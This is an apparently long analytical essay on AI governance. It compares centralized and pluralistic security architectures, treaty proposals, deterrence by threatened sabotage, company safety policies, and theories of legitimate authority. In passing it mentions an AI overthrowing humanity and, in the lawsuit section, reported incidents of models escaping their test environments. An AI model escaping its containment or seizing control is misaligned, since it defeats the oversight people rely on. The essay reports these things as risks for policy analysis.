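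MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average, so he means that events before 2100 will settle a substantial part of how well things eventually go. The standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by about 18 percent. He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgment, with no published calculation, and much of it rests on his expectation of explosive technological progress. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three.

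### Do early effects wash out?

The usual objection is that the effects of our actions fade over long periods. Empires fall and beliefs change, and almost nothing anyone did thousands of years ago has had a predictable effect on how good life is now. People who hold this view often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent, and conclude that preventing it is the only reliable way to help the distant future.

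MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Societies have kept changing partly because leaders die, children disagree with their parents, and rivals invent new weapons, and advanced technology could end each of these.

He also questions the exception for extinction. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization on Earth eventually. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build one too. Anyone who wants to prevent these outcomes for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that a human civilization would be better than its replacement. Someone who makes that judgment can't easily dismiss all comparisons between human futures.

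This is a good reply to anyone who makes the exception, but it doesn't show that a particular early step will have lasting effects. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised the harder objection that several long-lived institutions with conflicting values might go on fighting and evolving like competing species. MacAskill's mechanisms rule this out only if one power dominates, defenses hold, or the rivals can bind themselves by treaty. A world with many rivals and powerful weapons could stay changeable for a long time, but it would also be very dangerous.

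The choice between centralized and pluralistic security matters even if every effect fades within a few centuries. American export controls on encryption lasted about fifty years, and a bad security architecture could do terrible harm in that time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

It is hard to choose well at the start, which is a problem if reversal gets harder with time. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained why in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

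The offense-defense balance may not be measurable until the relevant weapons and defenses exist, and by then millions of people may have the models, or one authority may have the chips.

Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and choose options that are cheap to correct, rather than give up on control. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Several features tend to raise it, including long construction times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power and large irrigation schemes, among other projects.

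Giant AI data centers have most of these features, although developers have built some quickly. They may also be subject to what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". In his example, energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more energy, and the planners seem to have been right. AI companies that build ahead of demand could justify their next data centers in the same way.

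Published weights do no better by his standard. They need no large installation, but they effectively can't be withdrawn. His test therefore counts against both a rapid concentration of computing power and the immediate release of every new capability. It favors steps that leave time to notice a mistake, such as giving a model to a growing circle of users before publishing it, or building several smaller facilities under different owners. However, defenders outside the circle have to wait for the model, and small facilities lose economies of scale.

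Collingridge's advice also requires somebody who looks for mistakes and has the power to correct them. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions all of them. The assumption about power is especially doubtful for AI, because no single company or government can steer the technology for everyone, even at an early stage when change is easy. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide which people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over it.

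## Is anyone making the choice deliberately?

A deliberate choice between centralized and pluralistic security would require comparing them, but nobody with the power to choose appears to have done so publicly. Some researchers have compared them but can't act on their conclusions. Governments could, but their agreements in the fall of 2026 deal with narrower matters, such as reporting accidents and testing models.

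### An international project modeled on Intelsat

One of the most concrete plans for a central authority is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Several governments would develop AGI together. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a few important decisions (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

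Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project with nine founding members, which would centralize security under a tightly bound group. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations. Outsiders who respected the same limit would receive some of the profits and could buy access to models, but countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

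Votes depend on ownership. The United States gets 52 percent, the other eight founders share 15 percent, and all countries in good standing share 10 percent. Later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or publish its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together have 67 percent, which is barely enough.

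Companies could also invest, but without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 68 percent of the vote (52 of 77 points) and could make major decisions alone too. Forethought's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty omits that condition.

Voting rules would mean little if one country could take the models. The plan puts half of the project's computing power outside the United States, divides the encrypted weights among the founders, and gives all of them access to switches that shut down the data centers. Forethought acknowledges that the US government might not agree to the switches.

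The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat made a similar change: the United States owned about 61 percent of it in 1964, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent. But a country that controlled superintelligence would have much less reason to accept such a cut than one that controlled satellites.

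Forethought compares its proposed coalition with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the United Nations. It tentatively prefers the coalition, which could slow down at dangerous moments without leaving one country in control. The note's author has since become more hesitant, because they now think it more likely that any intelligence explosion will be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of this work.

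The same series contains a proposal for making a deliberate choice later. When AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that the conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months even though the great powers had already negotiated a draft. Governments would therefore need to compare the main options before the pause began.

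### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its starting point is rivalry between states. It rejects a hands-off approach to AI development because dangerous capabilities would spread, a moratorium because nobody could verify it, and an American race for a monopoly because rivals would try to stop it.

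Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, so none has much to gain from trying. The rivals fear that a state close to superintelligence will either dominate them or lose control of the system, and both outcomes threaten their survival. They can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make MAIM more stable by explaining what would trigger an attack and building data centers far from cities.

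They combine this with strict control over who else gets the technology. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the weights of capable models so that terrorists couldn't obtain them. The great powers would check one another, as in pluralistic security, but together they would keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM could make a crisis more dangerous. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, over something its rival might be about to achieve. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could mistake ordinary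 progress for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information. They have a point about hardware, since Epoch AI could estimate the size of a Chinese data center from its cooling units, and Iranian strikes have already disabled data centers in the Gulf. Software is harder to monitor, because a company could make a decisive improvement to its algorithms without changing how the building looks from above. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the kind of sudden lead it is most needed to prevent.

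### What people inside the companies want

Amodei proposes a mixed system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would require outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe airplane. Democracies would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, while each country kept authority over its own affairs.

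He also wants limits on the authority this would create, because he doesn't think anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. For example, a person facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, and courts might have an off switch for autonomous weapons.

Amodei argues for moving from voluntary disclosure to binding rules, and says much stricter rules may become necessary if AI becomes like nuclear material. He doesn't compare this plan with one in which most people have strong capabilities and defend themselves. Congress could adopt the testing rules, for which Anthropic has published draft legislation, but the coalition would need other governments.

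In the July 28 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement does not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

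The statement doesn't favor either architecture. It calls for creating the option to slow down the whole field, which no company or country can currently do. This makes it easy to support, but it doesn't specify who would decide to slow down or what would happen to anyone who refused. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, around the time it joined the letter against restrictions on open weights. The two positions are compatible in principle, but each strong model released with open weights gives more people the means to continue research during a slowdown.

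### What governments agreed in the fall

Presidents Trump and Xi met in the United States from September 23 to 25. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

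Afterward, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives no details of how either side would verify this. These steps could keep an accident from becoming a war, but they don't address who should hold dangerous capabilities. Bessent still wants American companies to stay ahead as a defense against Chinese models.

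Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Call on November 9. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. The signers promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control.

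The companies that signed the Paris Call include Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Hugging Face and Mistral, which support open weights. The declaration is a compromise that acknowledges both the danger of people removing safeguards and the value of open-weight development, but it doesn't explain what to do when the two conflict. It also sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

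At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build and use AI on its own terms. These proposals would combine shared oversight with more widely distributed computing power.

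The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier models and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Member states could use negotiations over these standards to compare centralized and pluralistic security. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI just days earlier, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

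| Proposal or agreement | Architecture | Compares alternatives? | Who could adopt it | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Centralized, under a US-led coalition | Yes | The United States and its allies | Research note and draft treaty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival powers check one another and restrict everyone else | Yes | The great powers | Published proposal |
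| Amodei's testing rules and coalition | Mixed | Partly | Congress and allied governments | Draft legislation from Anthropic |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Neither | No | The US government, with others | Request to the government |
| US–China dialogue | Neither | No | The two governments | Agreement on talks and an incident channel |
| Paris Call | Mixed, with national regulators and common standards | No | Any willing government or developer | Nonbinding declaration |
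| Guterres's framework | Open, with shared oversight | Not yet | UN member states | Request with a one-year target |

### Why deliberation lags

AI changes faster than governments make decisions. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. Even Guterres's one-year target, ambitious for a treaty, is longer than the four to seven months open-weight models usually take to catch up with closed ones. By the time countries agreed on how to handle today's best closed models, anyone could probably download open-weight models that match them.

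Rivalry puts anyone who waits for an answer at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard example from game theory to describe the problem. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. With invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each company does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3.

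An enforceable agreement could change this. If inspectors catch a violator with probability q and the penalty is worth c, racing against a company that has slowed down pays

4 − q × c

Keeping the agreement yields 3, so it is the better option when q × c exceeds 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations. The tools that the *Pacing the Frontier* signers want could raise q, but someone still has to impose the penalty. A coordinated slowdown therefore needs some central enforcement, even if the slowdown is meant to give many independent defenders time to prepare.

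Choosing well between centralized and pluralistic security requires evidence about which attacks AI makes easier and how well defenses work. The NSA and the AI companies keep much of that evidence secret, which keeps outsiders from comparing the two approaches themselves. The shared collection of test results in the Paris Call would help.

The question is also split among officials who each handle one part. Export officials decide who can buy chips, and in June they took two models offline. Procurement officials decide what limits a supplier can place on the military. Competition officials would have to judge whether companies may agree to slow down together. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to do so in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but states can't simply exempt companies from federal competition law.

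The November talks show how awkward this division can be. While Bessent was preparing to discuss cooperation with China, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to chips. Bessent had said his department and Commerce differed over chip controls, though he later played this down. Analysts expected the new limits to strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Both policies may be sensible, but somebody has to decide how much cooperation to give up for a larger lead.

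The White House task force that oversees the September Accord could bring these decisions together, but its published deadlines concern companies' internal controls, so they don't require it to compare security architectures.

### The case against a single choice

Perhaps nobody should make this choice in one large decision. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't solve complex problems by ranking all their values, listing every option and calculating which is best. People disagree about values, and nobody can predict the effects of a radically new policy. Lindblom thought officials should instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and adjust it when they see the results.

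This approach also lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. Lindblom's example is old-age insurance, which American liberals could support because it expanded welfare, and conservatives because it reduced unions' demands for private pensions. Bostrom and Buterin both favor better air filters, so a government can install them in hospitals without settling the two men's disagreement about how much central control the world needs. Different groups also notice different mistakes, so an agency that ignores privacy may soon hear from people who care about it.

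Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied a related arrangement called polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies are formally independent but take one another into account. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) describes how she and her colleagues compared American police services in similar neighborhoods in several cities. They found no case where a large central department did better than smaller ones across multiple measures, although reformers had assumed that merging small departments would improve service. Larger organizations did make more sense for specialized services such as crime laboratories.

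AI governance could divide work in a similar way. A few well-equipped institutes could test models for everyone, while cities, hospitals and companies chose their own defenses and copied what worked. Ostrom made the same kind of argument about climate change in 2009. She thought people who waited for a global treaty would lose years in which smaller governments could act and learn. She admitted that local policies can conflict, and that some places will benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

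Polycentric governance differs from pluralistic security, because many independent governments could all restrict dangerous models, and one government could let everybody have them. But polycentric governance needs several bodies that can act differently, so it would end if a central authority could overrule all of them.

### When mistakes can't be corrected

Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can still change course. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror made a similar objection to Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small adjustments are adequate only when current policies work reasonably well and neither the problems nor the available means of solving them change too abruptly. Advanced AI could violate all three conditions.

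Suppose each small experiment has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody can repair. After ten independent experiments the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent, and after fifty it is 64 percent. Each experiment teaches people something, but unless they use it to reduce the next risk, more experiments mean more danger. A bad police department mostly harms one city. An engineered virus or a published model can cross every border, so one jurisdiction's experiment may put all the others at risk.

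Small decisions can also add up to a large one, as they do in Arthur's model. An official who compares each new chip rule only with the previous one may never notice how much the rules have changed overall. Making a decision in steps doesn't keep it reversible if each step makes it harder to go back.

However, a single choice is open to the same objection. If one authority chooses badly for the whole world, nobody may be able to correct the mistake, and no other jurisdiction will have tried something better. The danger of irreversible error is therefore a reason to be careful with both approaches.

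It would make sense to treat reversible and irreversible steps differently. Governments can try out supplier contracts, testing rules and local defenses, then change the ones that fail. Publishing the weights of a much more dangerous model, or giving one project an unbeatable lead, calls for a deliberate choice beforehand. But it isn't always obvious which steps are reversible. Somebody has to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to require a deliberate choice before its weights are published, and a mistake in that judgment could be permanent.

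## Who has legitimate authority to decide?

A decision about whether a model is safe enough to publish affects people who took no part in deciding. Developers, presidents and judges can all make such decisions today, but being able to make them doesn't give anyone the right to.

### Power, acceptance and right

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does. An actor can have power without either kind of legitimacy. For example, Moonshot could publish Kimi K3 whether or not anybody thought it had the authority to.

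The right to rule permits an institution to act. Buchanan and Keohane think it also gives other people a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Someone who joins a club has this kind of reason to follow its rules, including those that seem pointless. An institution can have the right to rule without being perfectly just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions that met their own ideal, they would have no shared institutions.

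What people accept can differ from what is right. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), gives the example of social media, which let far more people speak, though many of them asked why a few companies should set the rules. He thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could cause the same kind of legitimacy crisis. Conversely, people may accept an authority only because it hides its mistakes.

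*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that good results aren't enough to make authority legitimate either, and that people who judge AI governance by its effects tend to overlook how decisions are made. If one company imposed the safest possible security architecture on the world, everyone else could still object that they had no say in the decision.

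### Four standards

The simplest standard is consent, under which an authority may bind those who agreed to it. But few people ever agree to be governed. Some philosophers reply that anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. David Hume objected in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A worldwide security architecture would be even harder to leave than a country.

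Agreement between governments isn't enough to make a global institution legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a dictatorship can't pass on consent its people never gave, and that requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. Weak democracies may also join an institution only because staying out would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

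A more demanding standard gives a say to everyone the decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what people decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for important matters means almost everyone on Earth. AI appears to be a clear case of a matter that affects almost everyone, and Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, infer that it should arguably be under democratic control.

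The practical obstacle is that no worldwide electorate, press or party system exists. There is also an objection of principle, based on a theory of democracy that Lefkowitz (2016) discusses in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. On this theory, equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. People in a crowded city have more to fear from an engineered virus than people on a remote island. Unequal votes could reflect this, but somebody would first have to decide whose stakes are larger.

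Under Joseph Raz's service conception, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. This account doesn't start from voting or consent. For example, a patient already has reason to take a safe dose of a medicine. If she is more likely to get the dose right by obeying her doctor than by working it out herself, the doctor's instructions have authority for her. She needs to be able to judge the doctor's record, even if she doesn't understand pharmacology.

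This standard suits technical questions, such as whether a model can help design a virus. It is much less suited to deciding how much surveillance people should accept for a lower risk of catastrophe, because experts have no special knowledge of how other people should weigh the two. The philosopher David Estlund called the step from "you know better" to "you may rule" the expert/boss fallacy. Raz himself excluded matters on which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

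Buchanan and Keohane wrote their own standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It has four main parts:

1. Minimal moral acceptability. The institution doesn't persistently violate basic human rights.
2. Comparative benefit. It achieves something valuable, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
3. Integrity. It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food program in Iraq failed this test badly, since more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
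4. Accountability. Outsiders can get the information to judge the institution, and people can challenge its goals and whom it answers to.

An institution has a stronger claim to authority the more of these criteria it meets. If the alternatives are bad enough, its claim may be legitimate even if it falls short on one. It must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors.

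Applying this standard to AI security raises two problems. Nobody knows the offense-defense balance, so nobody can say confidently whether centralized or pluralistic security has the greater comparative benefit. The standard also assumes institutions that, unlike governments, don't try to monopolize force. A central authority that could shut down data centers by force should probably have to meet a stricter standard.

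### Comparing the claimants

The table gives a rough assessment of each claimant by the four standards.

| Claimant | Consent | Say for everyone affected | Service | Institutional standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | From customers and investors | No | Strong on technical facts, weak on values | Outsiders have little power to hold them to account |
| National executives | Through elections, where these are free | Not for foreigners | Good information, but secrecy hides their record | Weak where rules are secret |
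| Legislatures | Through elections, where these are free | Not for foreigners | Slow, and dependent on experts | Strongest at home, with public debate and amendment |
| Courts | Through a constitution | Mainly the parties to a case | Good at checking decisions, poor at designing policy | Public reasons and appeals |
| International bodies | From states, some of them undemocratic | Widest, but unequal | Weak if they can't enforce rules | Varies by institution |
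| Publics | Direct, if someone asks them | Usually one country at a time | Depends on time and information | Need an institution to act for them |

### Developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, which is a good reason to consult them. They also have a claim as owners, since a company can normally decide what to do with something it built. But the right to sell a product doesn't include the right to expose strangers to unlimited danger, and most of the people an engineered virus would threaten have no contract with an AI company.

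Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the French developer Mistral criticizing its competitors and warning about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else." The same objection applies to Mistral, because a company that publishes model weights also decides for everyone else. If several companies decide separately whether to publish, the most optimistic one determines the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

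Some companies have tried to build checks like those on public institutions into their own structure. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its own reasoning. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary and legitimize how a company uses its power, but don't justify the company having that power. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and can choose most of the company's directors. This gives people without a financial stake some control, but the public didn't elect the trust's members and can't replace them.

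Anthropic's safety policy shows how easily a company can change its own promises. In the original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

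Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) also argued in its announcement that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that some of the security the old policy implied might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The new policy keeps some commitments on the condition that competitors do the same, and adds public risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

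The argument about competitors is reasonable, and Anthropic announced the change openly before it reached the highest thresholds. Critics see a broken promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some observers now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. OpenAI's recent pause provides some evidence on whether a company can stop alone. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A leading developer can evidently stop for a while, but the pause doesn't show that it could stay stopped while its rivals continued.

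Whether or not the change was wise, a promise that the company can rewrite by itself gives the public very little assurance. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. It seems to accept the general point, since version 3.0 suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

On November 18, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." Some signers have their own stake in the matter, including Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin, who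 co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

The unusual range of signers includes people who want to pause AI, advocates of open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said they shared a fear of any company that believes everyone would benefit from its dominance. They agree on who shouldn't decide, but they would struggle to agree on who should. However distinguished they are, they have no more of a public mandate than a company does.

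### National executives

An elected president has a mandate that no company has, and can act within days. Intelligence agencies know about threats that citizens can't see. By Raz's standard, these advantages could give an executive legitimate authority over, say, the response to an imminent cyberattack.

But people can only rely on such an authority if they can judge its record, and secrecy makes that difficult. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders would need to judge it. Their standard concerns global institutions, but the reasoning also applies to a government whose decisions affect the whole world. The administration's framework for reviewing models is open to this objection because it is unpublished.

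Abiri draws a similar point from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls systems that shape what people can know, have and do "automatic authorities." Lazar argues that those who design and deploy these systems owe people enough explanation to judge whether they are being governed legitimately. For AI security, that explanation would include who can restrict a model, on what grounds and for how long, and how to appeal.

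Emergency powers give executives a narrow legal basis for some decisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that American emergency law may allow the president to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but that a permanent system for approving models would need a new law from Congress.

The greatest difficulty is justifying authority over foreigners. The June directive applied to every foreign national, and none of them could vote for the government that issued it. About 77 million Americans voted for Trump in 2024, just under 1 percent of humanity. No other national leader has a mandate from most of the world either, and China's leaders have not faced a competitive election even at home. A national government's right to defend its own people doesn't entitle it to choose the security architecture for everyone else.

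### Legislatures and courts

A legislature has the strongest domestic claim to decide. Its members represent opposing parties, debate in public, and can set limits on both companies and the executive. A later legislature can also correct an earlier one's mistakes. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) uses the idea of a "chain of legitimacy" to analyze AI governance, and favors robust legal frameworks over guidelines. The chain weakens as it gets longer, though. Voters choose legislators, who give powers to an agency, whose staff make decisions most voters never hear about.

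Legislatures also tend to act late. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and reformed financial regulation only after the 2008 crisis had driven unemployment to its peak. They worry that even after Congress acts, an agency could write rules too slowly for AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026, although the Democrats who had just won control of it were stressing the need to.

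American courts would limit what Congress could do. Mark and Scher think the right to free speech probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights, so a law restricting the release of weights would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to convince a court that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

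On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order against developing more advanced models. They cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, as well as incidents in which models escaped their test environments. According to Claims Journal, the groups also argue that companies in other industries aren't allowed to supervise themselves when their products are this dangerous.

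The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta base their case on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI among five practices the groups call unlawful. It reported the day after the filing that no court had ruled on the claims. Eight states had also sued OpenAI in October, asking for an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure that the models shared human values.

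Unlike a company, a court lets both sides present evidence, has to explain its decision, and allows the loser to appeal. But a judge hears mainly from the parties and applies existing law, so a judge ruling on business practices wouldn't compare centralized and pluralistic security. The ruling also wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, which could go on publishing open-weight models while the American companies paused. Courts are better suited to checking other institutions, as Judge Lin did when she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

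### International bodies

The United Nations comes closest to including everyone, but its votes aren't proportional to population. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council is least able to act against the two states that matter most for AI.

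A smaller coalition could be more effective but less representative. In Forethought's proposed international project, the nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's people and two-thirds of the votes. Other countries could decline to join, but they would lose AI-related trade if they broke the project's limits. Their agreement would be open to Buchanan and Keohane's objection that nobody consents freely when refusing would be ruinous.

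Weak enforcement reduces an institution's right to decide as well as its power. Under the test of comparative benefit, a body that can't do what it exists to do loses part of its claim to obedience. For example, a treaty that stopped careful countries from building defenses while careless ones ignored it would have a weak claim to the careful countries' obedience. An institution therefore needs some power to have the right to decide, though power alone doesn't give it that right.

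Most international AI rules so far have been voluntary. Erman and Furendal (2022) observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that much of the regulation consisted of nonbinding ethics guidelines from transnational bodies. Companies can ignore such guidelines, so they need less authority than binding rules would, but they also protect people much less.

### What do the public want?

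Most recent polls on AI policy come from the United States, and they consistently find support for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In September, *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey, asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" In response, 76 percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation.

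People are less sure who should be in charge. In January, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, asked about 1,800 people how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Just over a third trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, while 55 percent answered "not a lot" or "not at all." But a June poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), found more concern about large technology companies than about the government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either political party to manage AI.

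Independent experts outside both government and industry are the most trusted candidates, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But somebody has to appoint the experts, and giving them the final word would raise Estlund's objection again. An elected body could let them judge what a model can do, but decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

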